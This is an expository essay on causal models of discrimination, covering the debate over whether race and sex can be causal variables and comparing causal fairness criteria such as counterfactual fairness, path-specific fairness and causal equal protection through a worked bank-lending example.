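In *Bayesian Networks and Causal Ecumenism*, Kinney (2023) rejects Gebharter's argument and defends *causal ecumenism*, the view that the same event can have causes at several levels of detail. Kinney argues that Bayesian networks are consistent with this view and that their wide use in science supports it. On this view, a bank can refuse an applicant both because they have no job and because they have low employment.

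If Kinney is right, an auditor does not need the most detailed possible description of every applicant to draw a causal graph. Records of whether people work full-time are not ruled out just because records of weekly hours would be more precise. But graphs at different levels of detail can answer different questions. The coarse graph of the bank correctly shows that low employment, as recorded, does not account for the gap between the groups, but only a graph with the program's own three levels shows that the program does not use ethnic group.

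*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* describes *causal consistency*, a condition for moving safely between levels. Suppose someone has trained a bird to peck at anything red. One graph describes objects by their exact shade, such as crimson or cyan, and another only as red or blue. Changing an object from crimson to cyan, or from scarlet to turquoise, in the detailed graph has the same effect on the bird as changing it from red to blue in the simpler one, so the simpler graph is causally consistent with the detailed one.

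The bank's "low" category fails this test because the coarse graph combines two changes that have different effects. Moving someone from full-time to part-time work lowers their chance of approval from 90% to 50%, while moving them from full-time work to no job lowers it to 10%.

### The same facts under different variables

Two sets of variables can contain exactly the same information and still lead to different arrows in the graph. *Bostock v. Clayton County* (US Supreme Court, 2020) concerned a man whose employer had fired him for being gay. To simplify the case, suppose the employer fires everyone with a same-sex partner and nobody else.

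| Employee | Partner | Sexual orientation | Fired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Woman | Straight | No |
| Man | Man | Gay | Yes |
| Woman | Man | Straight | No |
| Woman | Woman | Gay | Yes |

Suppose the variables are the employee's sex and the partner's sex. If we change a gay man into a woman and leave his partner a man, the employee keeps the job. The graph therefore needs an arrow from the employee's sex to the decision.

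Now suppose the variables are the employee's sex and sexual orientation. If we change the same man into a woman and hold orientation fixed, the employee is a gay woman and still loses the job. The graph has an arrow from orientation to the decision but none from sex. Given the employee's sex, we can work out orientation from the partner's sex, or the reverse, so both sets of variables contain the same information. Both graphs can satisfy the Markov condition and minimality.

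The Court's majority compared the man with a woman attracted to men and found sex discrimination. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman attracted to women. According to Weinberger, the choice of comparison depends on whether sexual orientation is part of sex as a social category and on why sex deserves legal protection, and facts about the individual cannot settle it.

### Whether race or sex can be a variable

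Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to giving sex its own node. They dispute *modularity*, the assumption that each part of a causal graph represents a separate mechanism, which one could change without altering the others. In a graph of Berkeley's admissions, sex influences an applicant's choice of department, and sex and department both influence admission. To find the direct effect of sex, one imagines sending everyone to the same department and comparing men with women. This assumes that sex would still affect the admissions committee in the same way as before.

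Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate their objection with religion. Suppose a graph has arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. The arrows represent attending Mass and holding the belief as effects that are separate from being Catholic. But both are plausibly part of what Catholicism is, just as hydrogen and oxygen atoms are part of a water molecule. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call such relations *constitutive*. They differ from causal relations in that the parts exist at the same time as the whole, while a cause comes before its effect.

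They accept that individuals can depart from the pattern, since many Catholics skip Mass, but their argument concerns the category. Suppose all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue. In a modular graph, "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects, but in reality Catholicism would have become a different religion, and we would have little idea how an employer would respond to its members.

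The same argument applies to sex if the social patterns around it are part of what it means to be a man or a woman. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann include among these patterns that more men than women apply to mathematics departments and that people associate mathematics with men. Changing these patterns would change sex as a social category, so there would be no reason to expect committees to react to it as they do now. On this view, the separate intervention that the graph needs is impossible, even with better technology.

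Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject a reply that a defender of the graph might make, that its node represents only physical sex, distinct from choice of department. They give the example of a decision-maker who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The rejection is irrational and perhaps cruel, but it is not discrimination in the legal sense, because earlobes have no wider social significance. Sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because sex affects how people are treated in so many areas of life. If the node includes these social patterns, choice of department is not a separate effect of it, but if the node excludes them, its arrow to admission no longer represents discrimination.

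This objection differs from the older worry that race and sex cannot be causes because nobody can change them. Clark Glymour rejects that worry: he agrees that nobody can manipulate race or sex in Woodward's sense, but still counts them as causes. "Race and Sex Are Causes" is the title of a 2014 commentary he wrote with Madelyn Glymour, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann list him among the philosophers who accept causes that nobody can manipulate. This position allows race and sex to stay in the graph as nodes, but the arrows out of them need another justification. Gebharter and Schurz's proof, for example, cannot provide it, because the proof requires a switch for every suspected cause. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2018), Kohler-Hausmann argues that people debating the practical limits on manipulation have missed the real problem, which is what the causal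 model takes race to be.

Hu continued the argument in *Direct Effects* (Phenomenal World, 2020), which discusses a National Academy of Sciences report on American policing. The report acknowledged abundant research on racial disparities but found little data on whether race influences policing "in a causal sense". How much of that research counts as evidence of such an influence depends on what one thinks race is. In 2024, Hu also reviewed evidence that the name on an application can change how people interpret the rest of it. For instance, an employer who thinks an applicant is Black may view the same university, home town or work experience differently.

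*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* gives a related example that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have both used. Suppose a man and a woman attend the same job interview, give identical answers, and both wear skirts and make-up. The woman is following a social norm and the man is breaking one, so comparing them also shows how the employer responds to gender-nonconforming men, even though a researcher might say that only gender differs between them.

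The objection is weakest against an arrow from a data field to a program's output. A tester can change "F" to "M" in a database without settling what sex is, and see whether the output changes. The objection is stronger against arrows that describe society, such as those from sex to education or income, and against arrows from sex to decisions by people who meet the applicant.

### Perceptions and signals

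Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study the effect of perceived race instead of race itself. An employer's perception has a definite start and is much easier to change than an applicant's race. This approach makes sense of résumé audits, but Weinberger argues that perception cannot simply replace race in the graph. An applicant may lack qualifications because of past discrimination, but not because of this employer's perception, since the employer had not yet met the applicant. The graph would therefore lose the indirect path through qualifications. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* adds that the original problem returns in a new form, since perceiving someone's race may not be separate from perceiving their name and education.

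Weinberger instead keeps race in the graph and varies a *signal* of it. The graph contains the path race → name → callback. An ordinary intervention on the name would make it independent of race, so the name would carry no information about race. In a *signal manipulation*, the researcher chooses a name that the applicant would plausibly have had if they had been of another race. In their résumé audit, Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records and a survey to find suitable names. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American names, because survey respondents did not perceive them that way.

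The method does not require race to be a biological trait, or to be nothing more than its signals. Weinberger compares race with the authenticity of a painting. Society values an original far more than a near-perfect copy. An experimenter cannot turn a forgery into an original, but can label an original as a forgery and see how much less buyers offer. The label affects their offers only because they take it as a sign of authenticity.

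Researchers can also study decisions made when a signal of race is blocked. Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) compared the racial disparity in traffic stops during the day with the disparity at night, assuming that police could not see a driver's race in the dark before stopping the car. A larger disparity in daylight would be evidence that police took race into account.

Kohler-Hausmann describes an imaginary society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss the social hierarchy that gives capes their meaning. Weinberger agrees, but adds that giving a commoner a cape and a stick is still a good way to find out whether people treat Royals differently on the pavement. This seems right, since one experiment with a cape does not change what it means to be a Royal,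 just as sending out a few thousand résumés does not change what it means to be Black. Weinberger's point therefore limits what the constitutive objection can show.

Signal manipulation works only if researchers can list the relevant signals and change them all. This is feasible for a written application, but much harder in person. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, researchers staged a play in which actors of the opposite sex copied Hillary Clinton's and Donald Trump's words and gestures. Many people in the audience reacted more negatively to the male "Clinton" than they had to the original, and some asked why he smiled so much. This does not establish that Clinton faced no sexism, because people may judge a smiling man and a smiling woman differently, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. The same problem applies to almost any gesture. Weinberger concedes that when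 the list of signals is open-ended, the claim that gender influenced the audience has no clear causal interpretation.

Weinberger also accepts that the method cannot separate race from class, because anyone who chooses signals of race has already decided how to distinguish the two. The method may also imply that a white applicant has not suffered racial discrimination if an employer rejects them because it mistakenly believes they are Black.

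*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* makes a more basic objection. Weinberger must treat names, education, social position and so on as signals of race, not as parts of it, to keep the graph modular. Race would then consist of little more than appearance and ancestry. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that view of race, so Weinberger avoids their premise instead of answering their argument.

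Weinberger has a strong reason to keep some causal notion of race. The law often allows an employer to reject someone out of simple dislike, but not because of their race. If changing a person's race meant changing everything about them, nobody could tell these two cases apart.

### Putting the group into the arrows

Di Bello and colleagues respond to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann with a different suggestion, based on work by the philosopher Daniel Malinsky. Malinsky treats questions about large-scale features of a system as questions about how strongly its variables affect one another. Di Bello and colleagues suggest that the strength of the arrows could similarly represent a person's social group, so the group would not need a node.

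In a hypothetical society with two ethnic groups, half of each group have degrees, and half the people without degrees have steady jobs. A degree raises the chance of a steady job by 40 percentage points in one group, but by only ten in the other because employers discriminate. The graph is

degree → steady job → approval.

The graph now represents each group by the effect of a degree, which is 0.4 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. If the bank approves 70% of people with steady jobs and 30% of those without, it approves 58% of the first group and 52% of the second. Changing 0.1 to 0.4 for the second group would remove the gap. This only requires imagining a labour market where a degree has the same effect for both groups, not the same person with a different ethnicity.

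*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* uses a model of mortgage lending to compare changes of this kind with changes to the decision rule. It shows that under some conditions every approval threshold perpetuates existing disparities in financial stability, unless the lender gives up Pareto optimality (the property that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). Changes to circumstances outside the lender's control may then be more effective.

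The drawback of this approach is that the graph no longer has an arrow from ethnic group to the output, so an auditor cannot use minimality to decide whether the arrow belongs there. The auditor would instead have to compare the strength of the last step between groups. If the bank approved 70% of steady workers in one group and 86% in the other, that difference would be equivalent to a direct influence. A difference in an earlier step, as in the example of degrees, would be equivalent to an indirect one.

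The suggestion also may not fully escape the objection. To estimate the strengths, a researcher must still sort people into groups. One could restore the node, with arrows into every variable whose probabilities differ between groups, and get the same figures. Changing the effect of a degree while leaving everything else unchanged also assumes modularity. Changing all the strengths together would avoid that assumption, but it would no longer separate direct from indirect influence. Di Bello and colleagues offer only a brief sketch, in which the group is the strength of a single arrow, and leave the details to another paper.

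### Race in a graph of its own

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* accepts that race may partly consist of features such as names and education, and puts race and these features in separate graphs. The detailed graph contains the features, the simpler one contains race, and modularity has to hold only within each graph. The graphs are related in the same way as the graphs of shades and colours in the bird example. One cannot change an object from red to blue without changing its shade, but this does not mean that colour has no effect on the bird. Similarly, intervening on race means changing some of the features that constitute it.

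This reply preserves the claim that race itself causes worse treatment, without reducing race to appearance and ancestry. But it rules out a single graph containing the path race → name → callback, so an auditor could ask whether the name affects callbacks, or whether race does, but not how much of the effect of race passes through the name.

The reply also depends on causal consistency. Changing the name on a résumé from Greg to Jamal and changing the university from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, may both count as changing the applicant's race from white to Black. If employers respond very differently to the two changes, then race, like the bank's "low" category, has no single effect. One could accept an approximate match and average the effects, but *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* acknowledges that deciding how close is close enough is partly a moral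 judgement. Whether any plausible definition of race would be even approximately consistent across settings remains an open question.

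## From causal paths to judgements of fairness

The Markov condition and minimality can help show that a protected attribute influences a classifier's output and whether any of that influence is direct. Whether the influence is wrong is a moral and legal question, and researchers have proposed several criteria for answering it.

Two versions of the earlier bank show where these criteria conflict. The *plain bank* keeps the original figures and approves 70% of applicants with steady jobs and 30% of those without, which amounts to 62% of the first ethnic group (A=0) and 46% of the second (A=1). The *adjusting bank* raises the approval rate in the second group by 16 percentage points, for applicants with and without steady jobs alike, so that a direct influence of ethnic group cancels the indirect one through employment. Suppose also that 90% of people with steady jobs would repay a loan, and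 50% of people without, whatever their group.

The criteria also require different kinds of causal knowledge. Some require only the graph. Others require the effects of interventions, which one can calculate from a causal Bayesian network if it includes every common cause. The most demanding require knowing what would have happened to a particular applicant had they belonged to the other group, and the Markov condition and minimality are not enough to determine such individual counterfactuals.

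### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced the criterion that the earlier methods for partly known graphs try to meet. For someone in group a with features x, it requires that

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X=x, A=a),

where Ŷ(a′) is the output the same person would have received in group a′. Their features may change along with their group. The motive is that past prejudice can shape the data a classifier learns from, and people cannot control which group they belong to.

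Ignoring a protected attribute does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them without asking about race. If it uses race as well as colour, it can separate the two reasons for choosing a red car. In a linear model, its best prediction then depends only on aggression and is counterfactually fair.

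Judging the plain bank requires a model of how the same person would fare in each group. In the earlier model, a person in the first group has a steady job if their random number is below 0.8, and a person in the second group has one if it is below 0.4. A steady worker in the first group would therefore have a 50% chance of a steady job in the second. Their chance of approval there would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%, not 70%, so the plain bank fails.

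No data can confirm this model because, as Kusner and colleagues accept, infinitely many sets of equations fit the same records and experiments. If ethnic group and employment share no hidden cause, the employment rates imply only that between a quarter and a half of the first group's steady workers would have had steady jobs if they had belonged to the second group. Their chance of approval would then have been between 40% and 50%. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) looks for ranges of this kind instead of relying on one model.

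Kusner and colleagues tried their approach on a survey of 21,790 American law students. They believed that race and sex affected every available score, so they used only the part of each score that race and sex did not explain. The root-mean-square error in predicting first-year grades rose from 0.873 to 0.918.

### Fair and unfair paths

Under counterfactual fairness, every effect of the attribute counts as a problem. Many people would accept some effects, such as the effect of sex on college admission through applicants' choice of department.

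Kilbertus and colleagues offer two ways to decide which causal paths are discriminatory. The sceptical one counts every directed path from the attribute to the output as *unresolved discrimination* unless it passes through a *resolving variable*, one that the attribute influences in a way we accept. The plain bank passes if employment is a resolving variable and fails otherwise. Applying this criterion requires only the graph and a moral judgement about each variable. *CausalPre* (2025), a method for preparing training data, uses a similar graphical check for the justifiable fairness described earlier.

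The more permissive view accepts every path except those that pass through a proxy, such as a name or a postcode. A classifier is free of *proxy discrimination* if

P(Ŷ | do(P=p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P=p′))

for all values p and p′ of the proxy P. Kilbertus and colleagues prefer to intervene on proxies because it is hard to say what intervening on race would mean. If the proxy is the ethnic group entered on the form, the plain bank passes, because its program ignores that entry. If the proxy is employment, it fails.

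A classifier may have to use the proxy P to pass a fairness test. Suppose each unit of P adds β to a feature X, and the classifier's output is a weighted sum of P and X. The output λ(X − βP) subtracts exactly what P contributed to X. If P were left out, its influence through X would remain. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that designing classifiers this way naturally produces violations of faithfulness.

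Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, measure the effect along whichever paths one considers discriminatory. They cite a 1996 ruling by a US appeals court, which asked whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". For the bank, this means treating applicants as members of the second group while giving them the jobs they would have had in the first. The plain bank would still approve 62%, so the direct effect is zero. The indirect effect is −16 points.

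Which paths are unfair depends on the case. Nabi and Shpitser note that a fitness test may be appropriate for construction workers but not for accountants, even though sex affects the results in the same way.

Their method limits the unfair effect while changing the estimated probabilities as little as possible. It then makes predictions by averaging over the variables on the unfair paths, which discards the information those variables contain about the individual. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, correct the variables instead. If biased examiners took five points off every woman's score, their approach would add the five points back and keep the rest of the information in the score.

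Both versions combine two situations that never occur together, since nobody is treated as a member of one group while having the job they would have had in the other. Estimating the average effect requires assuming that certain variables are independent across the two situations. Correcting an individual's data requires a full set of equations. Nabi and Shpitser illustrate the idea with a nicotine patch, which delivers the nicotine in cigarettes without the smoke. Similarly, an auditor can change the ethnic group on a form and leave employment unchanged.

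Recent work applies path-specific effects to auditing. *PopResume* (2026) uses them to evaluate AI systems that screen résumés, and *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) proposes a measure of path-specific harm, estimated by simulating interventions.

### Legal doctrines and business necessity

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) translates the two main doctrines of US discrimination law into causal terms. *Disparate treatment* concerns decisions that use the protected attribute itself. In a graph, this means that the attribute is a parent of the output, and minimality can help to decide whether it is. *Disparate impact* concerns neutral-looking rules that produce worse results for one group. An employer can defend such a rule as a *business necessity* if the rule relies on something relevant to the job.

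Under this reading, the plain bank is not guilty of disparate treatment. Whether it is guilty of disparate impact depends on whether using employment counts as a business necessity.

Earlier work on path-specific fairness put no limit on the effects along permitted paths. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, argue that the attribute should have the same effect on the output along such a path as it has on the true outcome. The plain bank meets this standard. The gap in employment lowers the second group's repayment rate by 0.4 × (90 − 50) = 16 points, and its approval rate by the same amount. If 80% of people without steady jobs repaid their loans, the gap would lower the repayment rate by only four points, and its effect on approval would be four times as large as its effect on repayment.

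This approach leads to *statistical parity*, or equal approval rates, if no path is permitted, and to *predictive parity* if every path is. Under predictive parity, people with the same score have the same repayment rate in every group. The two criteria cannot both hold unless the groups repay at equal rates. Plečko and Bareinboim see them as ends of a spectrum, but someone still has to decide which paths are business necessities. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) builds on Plečko and Bareinboim's causal versions of both criteria.

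A cut-off can also enlarge a justified difference. If everyone in one group scores 51% and everyone in the other scores 49%, a cut-off of 50% approves everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. *Mind the Gap* (2024) therefore distinguishes strong business necessity, which permits the whole difference, from weak business necessity, which permits only the difference already present in the scores.

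### Causal equal protection

Di Bello and colleagues begin with a trial for sexual battery. The prosecution supports the victim's testimony with evidence that the defendant grew up in a violent household and suffered abuse. This is *predictive* evidence, since such experiences come before a crime and make it more likely. Fingerprints and eyewitness reports are *diagnostic* evidence, because the crime causes them.

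This matters when the group influences crime itself. Suppose discrimination makes one group poorer, and poverty leads some people to steal. Even a court that relied only on fingerprints would then convict more of that group:

group → poverty → theft → fingerprints → conviction.

This court violates counterfactual fairness, because some of the thieves would not have stolen had they belonged to the other group. Di Bello and colleagues reply that the court is not at fault, since its verdicts differ only because the facts differ. They locate the injustice in how society distributes jobs and investment, and therefore exclude every path that passes through the true outcome Y. This defence would not apply to a court that used poverty itself as evidence, since the path group → poverty → conviction does not pass through Y.

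Diagnostic evidence can be biased too. Di Bello and colleagues imagine witnesses who tell the truth but will testify only against Black people. Race then affects the evidence along a causal path that does not pass through Y.

Di Bello and colleagues next consider a subtler case. Because of segregation, Black people tend to live closer to high-crime areas, so even unprejudiced witnesses more often see innocent Black people near crime scenes. Banning eyewitness testimony would be excessive, so they suggest giving it less weight against Black defendants. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose witnesses identify 10% of innocent Black defendants and 5% of innocent white ones, and the court convicts nobody without such testimony. If it convicts 20% of the innocent Black defendants who are identified and 40% of the innocent white ones, innocent defendants in both groups face a 2% risk of conviction.

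The correction adds a direct arrow from race to the verdict, so a rule that judged each path separately would forbid it. Di Bello and colleagues think an exception for corrections would be ad hoc. Their principle of *causal equal protection* instead adds up the influence along all the paths that avoid Y:

P(Ŷ=1 | do(A=1), do(Y=0)) = P(Ŷ=1 | do(A=0), do(Y=0)).

Here Ŷ=1 is a conviction and Y=0 means that the defendant is innocent. Setting Y blocks the paths through it, and setting A lets all the others act together. These other paths are summed because fairness, on this view, concerns how the court distributes the risk of a false conviction, and an innocent person's risk depends on all of them at once.

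Replacing both interventions with observations would turn the formula into the requirement of equal false conviction rates. In the earlier example of the biased jury and biased prosecutors, the court convicted 20% of innocent defendants of each race. But the jury would have convicted all of the innocent white defendants if they had been Black and had faced the same evidence. The two biases do not cancel in the causal sense, because the prosecutors' bias affected which cases they selected, while race did not change the evidence in any of them.

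The formula needs only the effects of interventions, but it fits some of Di Bello and colleagues' examples better than others. If the racist witnesses never make mistakes, they never testify against an innocent person of either race. The bias then affects only guilty defendants, so finding it requires repeating the test with Y=1.

Footprints are a harder case. Suppose a burglar left prints in a man's size 10. Sex affects shoe size, so relying on the prints seems to put innocent men at greater risk than innocent women. Di Bello and colleagues answer with the graph

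sex → shoe size → Y → match → verdict,

in which the influence of sex passes through Y. But this graph appears to violate the Markov condition. Among innocent people, those who wear size 10 match the prints and others do not, so Y does not screen off shoe size from the match. Adding the missing arrow from shoe size to the match creates a path that avoids Y, and the principle would then condemn ordinary footprint evidence.

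### Judging the adjusting bank

For a bank, the equivalent of a false conviction is refusing someone who would repay. Employment is predictive evidence, so its influence on the decision does not pass through repayment. With repayment set from outside, the plain bank's risk of refusal is 38% for the first group and 54% for the second, while the adjusting bank's is 38% for both. The adjusting bank therefore satisfies causal equal protection and the plain bank does not. Most of the other criteria do not give this result.

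| Criterion | Plain bank | Adjusting bank | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Reject | Reject | Individual counterfactuals |
| No unresolved discrimination (employment resolving) | Accept | Reject | The graph |
| No proxy discrimination (ethnic group on the form as proxy) | Accept | Reject | Effects of interventions |
| Path-specific fairness (employment path permitted) | Accept | Reject | Counterfactuals, averaged or individual |
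| No disparate treatment | Accept | Reject | The graph |
| Business necessity (employment path permitted) | Accept | Reject | Averaged counterfactuals |
| Causal equal protection | Reject | Accept | Effects of interventions |

Some verdicts change if one considers the path through employment unfair. The plain bank then fails every test that classifies paths. The adjusting bank passes Nabi and Shpitser's test, because the average effect along the two unfair paths together is zero. It still shows unresolved discrimination by Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, because it has a direct arrow from ethnic group. But their procedure for removing this discrimination would add such an arrow to cancel the influence through employment.

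Di Bello and colleagues' defence of discounting testimony also supports the adjustment. Without the adjustment, people in the second group who would repay face a higher risk of refusal because employers discriminated against their group. The direct arrow removes this disadvantage, which a rule forbidding the arrow whatever its purpose would leave in place.

The best argument against the adjustment is that it often helps people who did not lose out. In the model with one random number per person, the second group divides as follows.

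| Share of second group | Steady job now? | Steady job if in first group? | Chance of approval now | Chance if in first group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Yes | Yes | 86% | 70% |
| 40% | No | Yes | 46% | 70% |
| 20% | No | No | 46% | 30% |

The average is 62% in both columns, but each person's chance differs between the two. Those who lack a steady job because of their group are still 24 points worse off, while the others gain 16. Kusner and colleagues warn that equal average effects are compatible with strong discrimination against half the population and in favour of the other half.

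This is awkward for Di Bello and colleagues, who object to error rates partly because such rates do not show whether an individual would have been treated differently. They could reply that the bank cannot tell which applicants lost a job because of their group, but can at least equalise the risk. That reply is a reasonable defence of the adjustment as a policy, but a weaker answer to an applicant who is still worse off. The policy also leaves error rates unequal among people who would repay. They are more likely than others to have steady jobs, and the adjusting bank refuses 35% of them in the first group and 32% in the second.

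Influences can also cancel for each person separately. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, discusses an example by Plečko and Bareinboim in which gender A lowers performance X but directly raises salary. Performance is X = −A + U, and salary is A + X plus random noise. The two effects of A cancel, so everyone would have earned the same had their gender been different. Plečko and Bareinboim think it is wrong that these salaries count as counterfactually fair, because salary depends directly on gender and does not reflect a real difference in performance. Silva, who helped to devise counterfactual fairness, replies that it is a rule for building predictors, not for judging existing salaries. A predictor based on U contains no information about gender, even though U = A + X. A path-specific version of counterfactual fairness is appropriate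 for anyone who considers the effect of gender on performance legitimate.

### The dispute over demographic parity

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity (also called statistical parity), and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. If so, researchers could drop the causal model and compare approval rates.

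Silva accepts the first claim only in the special case where nothing confounds the protected attribute. Bhadane and colleagues prove it for Berkeley's admissions, assuming no hidden common cause. The claim fails in the earlier example of the employer who hires based on education, where religion predicts hiring without affecting it.

Demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness, even without confounding. Silva considers a predictor that measures how far someone's score lies above or below their own group's average, in standard deviations. Its distribution is the same in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. It is counterfactually fair only if each person would have kept the same relative position in the other group. If the correlation between a person's two possible scores is 0.5, people two standard deviations above the mean in one group would, on average, be only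 one above the mean in the other. Nobody can measure this correlation, because each person has only one of the two scores.

Silva argues that the proof by Rosenblatt and Witter goes wrong by constructing a mathematical variable from the predictor and then treating it as a real cause. The adjusting bank is a simpler counterexample to the unmodified claim. It approves both groups at the same rate, but someone in the first group without a steady job has a 30% chance of approval, while everyone in the second group has at least a 46% chance, so the bank can't be counterfactually fair under any model of individual counterfactuals.

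Silva's argument is convincing, but *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still repeats the claim and concludes that counterfactual fairness shares the weaknesses of demographic parity.

### The cost of causal criteria as design rules

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, study what happens when a designer chooses the most useful rule that satisfies a causal fairness criterion. They consider colleges that all value graduation but differ in how much they value diversity. They prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any rule that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness is *strongly Pareto dominated*, meaning that there is another feasible rule that every one of these colleges would prefer. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, other rules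 produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group.

Counterfactual fairness did especially badly, because it required the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their test score. The bank example shows how this can happen. Suppose the bank uses only ethnic group and employment, and the model with one random number is correct. Everyone with a steady job in the second group would also have one in the first, so people with steady jobs must have the same chance of approval in both groups. Half the people with steady jobs in the first group would not have one in the second, so applicants without steady jobs in the second group must have that same chance too. Anyone without a steady job in the first group would also lack one in the second, so the bank must give every applicant the same chance, as in a lottery.

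Adding a variable that race does not affect, such as age, would let the college select by age but still not by test score. The result does not hold if a change of race would shift everyone's score by the same amount, because the college could then use a different cut-off for each group. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare.

Silva's note does not discuss this theorem, but it offers a partial reply. Counterfactual fairness limits the information that goes into a prediction, and an institution can consider other aims when it turns predictions into decisions. The criterion alone does not determine how to allocate scarce places. This reply helps only if the permitted information still predicts something, which it does not in the bank's lottery.

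A defender can also say that worse outcomes do not refute the criterion. Someone who thinks it wrong for race to influence a decision may accept fewer graduates to prevent it, just as courts accept some false acquittals to protect innocent people. This defence is less persuasive when the rule also harms the group it was meant to protect. Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather estimate the consequences of each policy and weigh diversity directly against other goals. That approach also requires causal knowledge, but of how decisions affect people rather than how race affects decisions.

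Silva takes more seriously the worry that a counterfactually fair lender could leave some borrowers in debt. The lender might approve a business owner even though customers' prejudice makes the business more likely to fail. Silva argues that society should share the cost of failure, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks, instead of leaving the applicant to choose between a refusal and the full risk.
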